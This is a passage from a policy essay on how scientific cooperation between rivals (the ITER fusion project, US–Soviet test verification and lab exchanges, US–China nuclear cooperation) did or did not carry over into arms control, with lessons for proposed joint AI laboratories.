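The missile talks collapsed in 1983 even though the fusion exchanges had recovered, and the talks restarted months before Moscow proposed a joint reactor. ITER's engineers began joint design work only after the leaders had signed the missile treaty, so that work cannot have built the trust behind the treaty. The earlier fusion exchanges could have contributed, but they had been going on since the 1970s, through both good and bad years for arms control.

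Velikhov agreed with an interviewer that the thaw had provided the momentum for cooperation on fusion. *A Star Is Waiting to Be Born*, a February 1988 essay in the Los Angeles Times, argued that a better American–Soviet relationship would help the project and that the project would help sustain the relationship. That is a reasonable description of what people hoped for at the time, but there is much more evidence that better relations helped the project than the reverse.

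### Velikhov's two careers

The best evidence that cooperation on fusion carried over to arms control is Velikhov, who worked on both. In *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) call him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end that race. When American arms control advocates flew to Moscow in November 1983, he met them at the airport in a Princeton tie. He had visited Princeton's fusion laboratory several times. Years of such visits had plausibly made him and Americans more comfortable with each other.

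In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov gave a different account of how he came to work on arms control. He named three channels that brought him together with people who wanted to discuss nuclear war: a committee on arms control that linked the American and Soviet academies of sciences, the Federation of American Scientists, and meetings at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy.

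His influence in Moscow had other sources too. His expertise in high-powered lasers had helped make him an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons, and he was a friend of Gorbachev. By his own account, he helped persuade the Soviet leadership to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, more than two years before the Geneva summit. He later helped open a Soviet nuclear test site to American seismologists.

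So Velikhov did not need ITER to get into arms control, and his access to Gorbachev got fusion onto the summit agenda. Zhdanov is a less encouraging example of a scientist with roles in both cooperation and security, since he worked on eradicating smallpox and, it seems, on biological weapons. A government that wants a joint project to influence security talks would do well to choose a leader who already advises on security, though a project on crop yields may struggle to find one.

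### A project that outlasts quarrels

Congress ended American participation in ITER over money in the late 1990s, when relations with Russia were far better than in 1985. The remaining partners adopted a smaller, cheaper design. President George W. Bush brought the United States back in 2003, and China and South Korea joined the same year. The seven members signed the agreement to build ITER in 2006.

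Russia has remained in ITER since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That June, the White House announced that it would wind down research with Russian government institutions, but it had no authority to end Russia's participation in ITER, Ambrose reported for the American Physical Society. ITER's rules include no procedure for expelling a member. The European Union's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed in 2025 that Russia could not be excluded, according to the campaign site Leave Russia.

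The other members also need Russian parts. Most contributions to ITER are components, and one of Russia's is a huge ring-shaped magnet for the top of the reactor. It was due to leave Russia in May 2022, but sanctions on Russian ships delayed it until November. *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion* (2022) quotes Leonid Khimchenko, a Russian ITER scientist, as saying that the reactor would not work without the magnet.

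Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, told Monocle that the war had brought "no change" to the project, apart from indirect effects on the work. Critics find that alarming. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception and argues that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts. In September, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) said Brussels faced a dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology.

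None of this cooperation protected arms control. In February 2023, three months after the magnet left, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

ITER has also been slow and expensive. In 2006 its members hoped to switch it on in about ten years. In 2024 ITER's management scheduled the start of research for 2034 and full fusion experiments for 2039. Assembly is now going well. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, the latest almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). But the European Union's auditors warned in October 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's share had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion*, 2026).

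### Why CERN could cut its ties

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia on November 30, 2024, over the same war. About 500 people at Russian institutes had been involved in its work.

CERN could end its cooperation with Russia more easily than ITER could. Russia was never a member of CERN, only an observer with a fixed-term cooperation agreement. Russia had no vote, and the member states let the agreement expire. CERN's main accelerator was already running, so others could take over Russia's share of the work, though at some cost. ITER would have had to expel a full member without any rule for doing so, and then replace components for an unfinished machine.

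Even CERN kept some ties through a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organization near Moscow in which Russia is the leading member.

The level of European trust in Russia does not explain the difference, since many of the same governments were involved in both decisions. ITER, like the International Space Station, kept going because its partners depended on each other and could not easily separate. ITER is a strong example of a lasting institution, the second grade of carry-over, but it offers little evidence that trust spread to security.

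### What a shared AI laboratory could copy

Advocates of a shared AI laboratory could copy ITER's legal structure. A treaty with no expulsion clause would make it harder for one government to expel another during a dispute. Members' dependence on one another would be more difficult to copy, because the United States and China can each train frontier models alone. Either could leave with little loss, much as the United States left ITER in the 1990s.

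The founders could try to make countries depend on one another by having each supply a part that the laboratory could not run without. ITER's experience suggests that this has drawbacks. Its members wanted everyone to learn, so Europe and South Korea both build sections of the same vacuum vessel, and Russia and China make the same kind of magnetic coil. An ITER official told Åberg that any engineer would advise having a single manufacturer for the vessel. In AI, sharing the work this way could mean teaching a rival to make the chips that American export controls are supposed to deny it.

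Countries could cooperate on fusion while keeping their export controls. When Reagan endorsed the project, the White House's *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985) promised strict adherence to Western limits on sensitive technology and noted that scientists in many countries already understood the basics. The partners could share a great deal because nobody expected to sell fusion power for decades. Frontier models already make money and find weaknesses in software, so a joint AI laboratory that excluded everything sensitive might have little of importance left to study. It would also have to work much faster than ITER, which took 21 years to get from a summit statement to a construction agreement.

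ITER gives no good reason to expect that a shared laboratory would lead to limits on frontier AI. Such a laboratory might still be worth building for its research, or to keep specialists in contact through years of poor relations.

The 1969 visit to Moscow, which needed only a small team and a laser, may be a better precedent. Like Artsimovich, an AI developer that says its model refuses to help with biological weapons has a reason to want outsiders to believe it. The developer could invite a rival country's researchers to run their own tests, provided they could do so without copying the model or revealing dangerous information. The tests would not uncover a model the developer was hiding, but they would give both countries some practice in checking a claim about frontier AI.

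## How did rivals come to cooperate on nuclear weapons safety and verification?

The United States has sometimes helped a rival make its nuclear weapons safer and sometimes refused, even though an accidental explosion in one country could start a war that reaches the other. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). These cases resemble frontier AI more than cooperation on vaccines or fusion does, because they involved the dangerous technology itself.

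One device Washington could share is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, when it had thousands of warheads at bases in Europe and worried that a rogue officer or an ally might use one. The first versions were fairly simple. Engineers built later ones into the warhead's electronics so that a thief cannot easily bypass them. Entering too many wrong codes also disables the weapon.

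Ding compares four occasions when Washington considered sharing safety and security technology.

| Country | Years | Technology | Technical ties with the United States | Did Washington share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple locks | Weak | Yes |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices | Not strong enough | No |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Not strong enough | No |
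| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Strong | Yes |

Ding argues that the more complex a safety device is, the more trust rivals need to share it. Once Soviet engineers know that American warheads have coded locks, they can design a simple version themselves. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn on the job and find hard to write down. Engineers have to pass it on in person, and an American who explains why nobody can bypass a lock comes close to explaining how the warhead works. Each side therefore needs confidence that its secrets are safe, which Ding thinks only repeated technical contact can provide.

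This trust is narrower than the kind Kydd defined. Russian and American engineers could be confident that secrets would not leak from a meeting without knowing whether the other government would honor a treaty.

### Was it the technical ties?

There are only four cases, and just three involve complex devices. If one of those three succeeded for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the country with the strongest technical ties.

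Russia was also unusual in that it wanted help. In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union collapsed, Viktor Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked Washington for help with weapon safety and security, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. Siegfried Hecker, who then directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (2011) that guards at Russian nuclear sites often went unpaid and their guns were not always loaded. Most American officials readily accepted that this was dangerous for everyone.

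Russia also had less to gain from American secrets. Hecker considered scientific cooperation with China riskier because the Chinese weapons program was less sophisticated, so its scientists could learn more. Cooperation with Pakistan faced a legal obstacle. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, too late to count as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids the United States to help countries without that status acquire nuclear weapons. Lawyers could argue about whether a lock counts as help, but the question didn't arise for Russia or China because the treaty recognizes both as nuclear powers.

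On the other hand, Hecker found that Pakistan's nuclear scientists were not accessible to outsiders, as one would expect from Ding's argument. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants' recollections are more useful because they give some evidence of how one kind of work led to another.

### The exchange with Russia's weapons laboratories

In February 1992 Hecker flew to Sarov, the closed city where the Soviet Union had built its first atomic bomb. Yuli Khariton, the 88-year-old physicist who had led that work, met him on the tarmac and said, "I have been waiting 40 years for this."

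That December, Russian specialists came to Los Alamos to discuss a storage site for nuclear material. Outside the main talks, they asked whether the two countries could also discuss dismantling warheads. Washington was slow to respond. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of 22 people involved, several of whom describe how the laboratories went ahead anyway. Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, set aside $1 million from its weapons program for work with the Russians. By the end of September 1993, the Americans had 40 projects under way, worth a total of only $500,000, and had dealt with several hundred Russian specialists.

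Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only two more short rounds. Paul White of Los Alamos attributes the speed to the trust the scientists had already built. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement that December.

Some of the cooperation that followed was highly sensitive. Each country developed a system for monitoring a warhead inside its container, then the two swapped systems and tested them. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, Americans explained how they used a solvent to remove explosives that had stuck to other parts of a warhead, and the Russians said the United States "has given us a gift". An American program manager, writing for the Stanley Center (2023), recalls a related program in which the Pentagon worked closely for 18 years with the secretive Russian military organization in charge of warheads.

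Money was part of what drew Russian weapons scientists to cooperate. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a weapons institute in Moscow, admits that he and his colleagues were at first motivated by curiosity and "materialistic interest". Rodion Voznyuk, from a different institute, insists that economic reasons were not the main driver. Cooperation shrank in the 2000s, once Russian laboratories were no longer desperate for funds, which makes Barmakov's account easier to believe. But by then Russian security services were also restricting access, and the American side was making new demands about legal liability.

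Participants also attribute the decline to the program's move into arms control, a reason that bears directly on carry-over. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 2000, they added warhead dismantlement in a deliberately vague sentence. Laboratories then began working on "transparency", ways for one country to confirm that the other was destroying its warheads. Several Americans think the program lost its focus as it took on more arms control work. Voznyuk recalls that the Russian authorities rejected some of this work as too sensitive, and that in 2003 politicians told his side not to sign new contracts. The agreement expired in 2005, though Ding follows the case until 2007.

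The laboratories completed considerable research on verifying dismantlement, but White says neither government has ever used it in practice. Cooperation helped each country look after its own warheads but did not lead to checks on the other's. If AI follows the same course, American and Chinese laboratories might spend years exchanging methods for preventing accidents without either government agreeing to admit inspectors.

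Olga Vorontsova, a Russian participant, is more hopeful. She thinks the program served its original purpose and showed that rivals can do sensitive work together "in the absence of political friendship".

### American instruments near a Soviet test site

Some Russian participants trace their confidence in the Americans to events before 1992. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific leader of one of the two Russian institutes that designed warheads, told Hecker that joint nuclear tests in 1988 were "determinative for the entire follow-on cooperation". Independent scientists had reached Kazakhstan before these official tests took place.

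Frank von Hippel, Roald Sagdeev and Thomas Cochran, three physicists who took part, describe the cooperation between Soviet and US scientists in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov, the fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed that scientists set up a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, which he said they could do without anyone's permission.

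At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that his employer, an American environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council, run seismic stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences around both countries' nuclear test sites. Velikhov spent the weekend getting government approval and then signed the agreement. The Americans arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9, and the team began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

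The project aimed to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but very small tests, according to AC4, a research center at Columbia University. Experts in Geneva in 1958 had been unable to tell weak explosions from earthquakes. The project's seismologists used instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally do. Recordings from Norway in 1979 illustrate the advantage. The low frequencies showed a distant earthquake, while the higher frequencies showed a sharp spike from a half-kiloton Soviet test, a tenth of the size the 1958 experts had hoped to identify.

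The two teams also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations. This did not require a nuclear test, so they could do it even though Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear testing.

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a measure to halt American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic impact on the House. The Senate took another six years to pass a halt, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law in October 1992. The law also required talks on banning all nuclear tests. Negotiators completed a treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

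The three physicists are describing their own success, and many other people also wanted a test ban. But the joint project on detecting nuclear tests is easier to link to an arms agreement than polio vaccines or weather satellites are. The project and the later treaty both dealt with nuclear tests, and Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who attended the Moscow workshop, worked on the measure that the House passed.

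Velikhov needed a powerful patron to overcome the limits on his openness. In July 1989, with Gorbachev's backing, he borrowed the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile, for one day so that Soviet and American scientists could test whether radiation detectors could find the warhead. A detector on a helicopter picked it up from as far as 70 meters away. The Soviet Union's chief weapons designer supervised in person to make sure the measurements gave away nothing about the bomb.

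### Measuring each other's bombs

The official tests of 1988 arose from a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed it in 1974, promising to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate had not ratified it. Each side accused the other of cheating, and about 160 such complaints were on file in Geneva, according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996).

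The accusation of cheating came partly from a calibration error caused by geology. Lowenthal (2011), in *Science Diplomacy for Nuclear Security*, explains that the rock under the Nevada test site is relatively soft and absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. A bomb of the same size therefore shook the ground more at Semipalatinsk, and Americans who judged it by Nevada's standards overestimated its size.

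In 1984 Reagan proposed a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole drilled near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave travels along the cable, and its speed gives an accurate estimate of the explosion's size. But the method required someone from the other side to bring a cable close to a live nuclear weapon.

The two governments made no progress on this for three years. Hecker thinks the change came with the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev asked their nuclear scientists to develop methods of verification. Don Eilers, who had helped invent CORRTEX, dates it to September 1987, when the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to negotiate seriously. Either way, politicians made the decision. Cochran's seismologists may have helped by showing that Americans could work near Semipalatinsk without disaster, but neither Hecker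 nor Eilers credits them with the change.

In January 1988 an American delegation of 20 arrived at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet specialists visited Nevada the same month. The two sides then had to agree on the equipment. Soviet experts worried that the cables would pick up electrical signals from the bomb that could reveal how it worked. At first they struggled to explain this, because a full explanation would itself have revealed secret information. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency signals, which the measurement did not need. Avrorin told Hecker that this was how the two sides learned to work together at the edge of classified subjects.

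Ding's argument depends on this sort of experience. The engineers learned in practice that they could raise a concern about secrets without revealing them, and that the other side would help solve the problem. Inspectors at an AI data center would face a similar difficulty with secrecy.

On August 17, 1988, Hecker sat in the control room in Nevada across the table from Mikhailov, the scientific leader of the Soviet delegation. Hecker hoped the American bomb would work but stay under 150 kilotons, and Mikhailov hoped his cable would measure the yield properly. The bomb and the cable both worked as they had hoped. The two sides repeated the experiment at Semipalatinsk on September 14.

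The scientists then spent two months in Geneva going over the results. According to Lowenthal, Avrorin considers these discussions the most valuable part of the exercise because the experts had to explain every detail and every possible error. The arguments were sometimes heated, but these scientists had measured the explosions together, while the experts of 1958 had only a single American underground explosion to argue about.

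The two governments then ratified the treaty in 1990. C. Paul Robinson, one of the Americans involved, called the experiment "try-before-buy verification". This was a sensible way to deal with suspicion, because each government could see what the method revealed before accepting it permanently.

One participant, Voznyuk, gives the experiment less weight. He called it important but assumed at the time that it was a one-off whose effect would fade. He also credits US Secretary of State James Baker's visit in February 1992 and the laboratory directors' exchange soon afterwards. Without the Soviet collapse, the relationships formed in 1988 might have led to much less.

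### What earlier friendships contributed

Velikhov's account suggests that the channels that led to his project with Cochran were mostly about nuclear weapons, not crops or weather. The Soviet and American academies of sciences began arms control talks in 1981, and von Hippel and colleagues say that Velikhov and Sagdeev benefited from meeting physicists there who had advised the American government. After Reagan announced his plan for missile defenses in 1983, Velikhov formed a committee of Soviet scientists that wrote to American colleagues about the plan. The Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired, wrote back, and scientists from each side then visited the other.

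Even these meetings were slow to produce anything. William Perry, a former American defense secretary, remembered that for years the Soviet participants followed a script from the Kremlin. Around 1987 he heard them disagree with each other for the first time and took it as a sign that the Cold War might be ending. By his account, the talks let an influential American notice a change in Soviet policy that they hadn't caused.

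The best-known talks of this kind are the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, first met in July 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes a project concerned with nuclear danger from the beginning. In 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists that included Albert Einstein had called on scientists to meet and discuss this danger. The organizers hoped that a shared scientific training would let participants put national loyalties aside during discussions.

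Kraft and Sachse found that posturing along national lines was a constant feature of the Pugwash meetings of scientists, as the leaders had mostly expected. They still consider trust between the scientists vital to the project, partly because the organizers wanted to pass ideas quietly to governments. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth credits Pugwash with ideas that shaped policy on the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Kraft and Sachse call the question of its influence on governments "thorny".

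All of this supports expert talks about the dangerous subject itself. The best evidence for carry-over from ordinary science is the relationship between Max Fowler at Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii in Sarov, who both used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields. They knew of each other's work from 1965, but Soviet authorities kept Pavlovskii from attending conferences that year and in 1979, and the two did not meet until 1982, in Siberia. They became friends, although Fowler admitted that each was also trying to get information out of the other. At one conference Fowler had to admit that Los Alamos had copied one of Pavlovskii's devices, and Pavlovskii later asked why they hadn't ordered it from him.

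In June 1989 Pavlovskii proposed a joint research program in a letter, which Fowler took home. Fowler did not think the offer was serious and had no way to reply. The two laboratories could begin the research only after the Cold War ended. DeVolpi points out in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (2012) that American weapons laboratories had systematically opposed diplomacy like Hecker's during the Cold War, so Soviet secrecy was not the only obstacle.

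But once the laboratories were free to work together, the trust built through ordinary science seems to have carried over into the more dangerous work of securing nuclear material. Russia's atomic energy ministry turned down the American government's offer to help secure its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which lay in hundreds of buildings across the country. The scientists who were already doing physics together succeeded with a different approach, and in June 1994 Hecker signed the first contracts with three Russian institutes to protect such material. Los Alamos Science calls the earlier research a "springboard" for this work.

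Advocates of low-risk AI projects could reasonably cite this case, though it fits their proposal only loosely. Los Alamos is praising its own work, and Hecker names the 1988 tests as the other source of trust. More importantly, Fowler and Pavlovskii worked in weapons laboratories on a subject closely related to weapons. The nearest equivalent in AI would be open research shared by engineers who also build frontier models.

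Cooperation also spread in the opposite direction, from weapons to ordinary commerce. At a workshop on dismantling warheads in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested to Mikhailov that Moscow dilute uranium from old weapons and sell it as reactor fuel. Over the next two decades, Russia diluted 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads in a deal worth roughly $17 billion. The fuel supplied about half of what American reactors needed.

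At a symposium in 2011, the American science diplomat Norman Neureiter recommended that countries without mutual trust begin with uncontroversial science. "You cannot jump in" and ask about a country's nuclear weapons program, he said. He hoped that confidence would spread through the other society until its nuclear experts were ready to talk. Neureiter was describing his work with Iran, where scientists had little chance of meeting their nuclear counterparts. His argument is reasonable for countries with almost no contact, but American and Chinese AI researchers already know each other well, so they have less need to begin with easier subjects.

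### Agreements that began with a shared danger

Some useful agreements needed hardly any trust to begin with. The clearest case is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were still unfriendly. It used teletype rather than telephone so that leaders would have a written text and time to think about it.

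Even the hotline raised a small version of the problem Ding describes, because the two governments had to keep their messages secret from outsiders without revealing to each other how they made their own codes. They used commercially available machines and exchanged tapes of random characters to scramble the messages, a method simple enough for technicians who barely knew each other.

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent word to Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, not to join the war. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war.

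A month before that war, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Ships and aircraft from the two navies regularly followed each other at close range, and crews sometimes aimed guns at each other for practice. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two governments promised to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. They signed it at the Moscow summit on May 25, 1972, after the science agreements and before the missile agreements.

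The agreement's timing suggests that it too benefited from détente. But officers and diplomats negotiated it because they feared collisions, and they did not need a joint scientific project to do so. American naval officials later reported that dangerous encounters had become rarer. The agreement also required the navies to review incidents every year, and these meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington was cutting back scientific exchanges.

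Nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union continued despite their rivalry at sea. On February 12, 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea that Moscow said were violating its waters. Nuclear specialists from each side had visited the other's test sites weeks earlier, and the two countries kept preparing for the joint tests after the collision.

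Verification was easy in the naval case because a captain could see how close the other ship was. A promise to report serious accidents with frontier AI would be harder to check, since an accident inside a company's data center may leave nothing visible to a foreign government. But failing to report an accident would usually harm the other side less than secretly breaching a limit, so the two governments could begin with less trust than a limit would require.

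## What did decades of American–Chinese scientific cooperation carry over into?

The United States and China have done ordinary science together since the 1970s, although their engineers have never measured each other's nuclear explosions. Their scientific cooperation is the closest test of what low-risk AI projects between them might lead to.

### An offer of science in 1978

In July 1978 Frank Press, the seismologist who advised President Jimmy Carter on science, led a delegation to Beijing. He offered China joint work in agriculture, seismology, public health, space science, high-energy physics and the search for natural resources. The Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, also wanted to send students, so Press telephoned Carter to ask whether 5,000 could come. Carter told him to let Deng send 100,000. The two countries did not establish diplomatic relations until January 1, 1979. At the end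 of that month Carter and Deng signed an agreement on science and technology, the first major agreement between the two governments.

Millwood (2021), in *An 'exceedingly delicate undertaking'*, argues that science helped bring about this recognition. A committee of American scholars had been trying to restart exchanges since 1966 and succeeded after Nixon went to China in 1972. The committee grew impatient because China sent more delegations than it received, and many of the Chinese delegations came to look at useful technology, such as mining and petrochemicals. In 1976 the committee, which Press then chaired, postponed two of the seven visits China had planned. By the end of the year Beijing had agreed to equal numbers of delegations.

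When the committee asked in 1977 for longer visits and student exchanges, a Chinese vice premier replied that any expansion would have to wait for diplomatic recognition. The committee concluded that politics had to come first and urged the Carter administration, which Press had by then joined, to use science as an incentive in the recognition talks. In December 1978 Deng accepted recognition even though the United States would go on selling arms to Taiwan. Millwood thinks Deng probably would not have accepted without the committee's campaign.

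The dates limit this claim but don't refute it. Carter had decided by May 1978 to seek recognition during his first term, according to both the U.S. State Department and *The Establishment of Sino-U.S. Diplomatic Relations*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry also records that talks on the terms began in early July. Press's offer therefore cannot have changed Carter's mind. It may have made Deng more flexible about Taiwan, but Deng also wanted American support because China's conflict with Vietnam, a Soviet ally, was getting worse. Moreover, the scientists' relationship could not have flourished without the governments' first moves in the early 1970s, as IDA, an institute that does research for the Pentagon, points out.

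Even if Millwood is right, science mattered because China wanted it badly and the Americans could withhold it, not because it built trust. The Americans have since lost most of that advantage. When the cooperation began, fewer than one in 200 college-age Chinese attended college. China now graduates more than twice as many students as the United States, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. An American offer of joint crop monitoring would therefore give the United States much less leverage.

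### From particle physics to nuclear safeguards

Cooperation between the nuclear laboratories is a better case for carry-over. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a first-hand account by a former director of Los Alamos.

The month Press was in Beijing, 12 Chinese scientists interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers spent two days at Los Alamos. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about using X-rays to analyze a 2,500-year-old sword. Three years later a Chinese vice premier, Fang Yi, asked Louis Rosen, who ran the laboratory's big particle accelerator, how he would modernize Chinese science. Rosen said he would send hundreds of the best young researchers abroad every year, each for at least a year. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some of them, and Rosen persuaded Washington to agree.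 The accelerator already had about 1,000 outside users a year, so foreign visitors were not unusual.

Sun Zuxun was one of the first to come, and worked at the Los Alamos accelerator in 1982 and 1983. In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency and needed to learn about safeguards, the measurements and bookkeeping that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. American laboratories began training Chinese specialists the same year, and Sun returned to Los Alamos several times for this work. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long safeguards visits to American laboratories. Led by Sun, they laid the foundation of China's safeguards system, starting with its first two nuclear power plants.

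Sun's career passes two of the tests for carry-over. The harmless physics came first, and he then applied what he had learned to a more dangerous field, and even to a kind of verification. But China wanted these skills, and using them at civilian power plants did not limit its weapons.

Cooperation in physics also led to talks about nuclear weapons. Wolfgang Panofsky, the retired head of Stanford's accelerator center, was China's official adviser on a particle collider in Beijing. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, describes how Panofsky used a trip there in May 1988 to start a dialogue on nuclear arms control. When he saw the list of people he would meet, he called it "somewhat frightening", because several of them worked directly on nuclear weapons. Panofsky was qualified for these talks by more than his work in physics, since he also chaired the American committee that had held similar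 talks with Soviet scientists.

Wang suggests that the dialogue "may also have helped convince the authorities" to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the ban on all nuclear tests in 1996. Wang's caution is sensible. In 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior official of China's nuclear weapons academy, told Hecker that China would certainly sign the test ban, but only after a few more tests, and it did. France also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and finished a series of tests before signing the ban, although nobody had used a collider project to win its support. The talks with Panofsky may have helped Chinese scientists understand the treaties, but there is less reason to think they changed what China was willing to give up.

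### The laboratory exchange

Yang Fujia, the physicist who gave the talk about the sword, was also close to the founders of the Chinese bomb program and had worked at its test site at Lop Nur, in the remote northwest. Few people knew this, even in China. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to become the first Westerner to visit the site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rocks so that his old colleagues could study how the ground carried vibrations. Americans had misjudged the size of Soviet tests because of how the ground carried vibrations.

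Agnew's hosts wanted American help with coded locks for their warheads. American officials refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the legal objection to helping Pakistan came up for China too, although the treaty counts China as a nuclear power. Agnew thought the refusal shortsighted. (Ding blames weak technical ties for Washington's refusal in the 1990s.)

Neither country treated these visits as purely scientific. Five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in June 1990, and three of them were associated with foreign intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists, and Hecker finds it extraordinary that they still showed the group so much.

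In March 1994 Hecker visited Beijing and found lax safety and security at a civilian nuclear institute that Sun now ran. He proposed an exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories, like the one he had begun with Russia, and the State Department authorized it in late July. Yang advised him by fax that he could work directly with the weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military authorities in Beijing if he came as an official, and that there should be "no mixing". This arrangement made it easier to get started, but it also separated the scientists from the people who decided policy.

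Hecker wanted to begin with basic research, which he calls "always the best place to start to build trust", but Washington did not let him. Most officials worried about Chinese spying and about possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the exchange to safeguards and nonproliferation, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Los Alamos could not follow up the research it had discussed with the Chinese weapons scientists, and it lost its close ties with them.

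Within those limits, the two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. They worked on export controls, monitoring equipment, technology for verifying agreements, and ways to secure and account for nuclear material. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine the technologies that protect nuclear material into one system.

The American laboratories then proposed exchanges on how to verify a test ban, along with work on environmental science and nuclear waste. They hoped the wider research would create enough trust to discuss the safety of nuclear weapons. Advocates of low-risk AI projects have a very similar plan, but the laboratories never got to try theirs.

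### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarines, and some information about six other warheads.

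By Hecker's account, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the American government announced it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The Chinese government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and the exchange between the two countries' weapons scientists has never recovered.

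By late 2003, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was calling American–Chinese relations the best since Nixon's visit. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, wrote to Beijing about resuming the exchange that had collapsed. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of the Chinese program, asked for another letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", and Qian insisted on both.

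Qian's demand was partly personal. Many Chinese believed the Cox Report, and the pioneers of the country's weapons program found that even their family and friends thought the bombs were copied. Contrary to what a sceptic would expect, cooperation did not recover once the leaders were on good terms again, because the way it ended had left a grievance of its own. A failed project did the same kind of damage in the worked example.

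Some cooperation resumed with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve physical protection at 11 Chinese facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker believes that better practices also reached the weapons sites through the civilian institute where Sun had worked, but admits that outsiders cannot be sure how much.

### Could the exchange have led to arms control?

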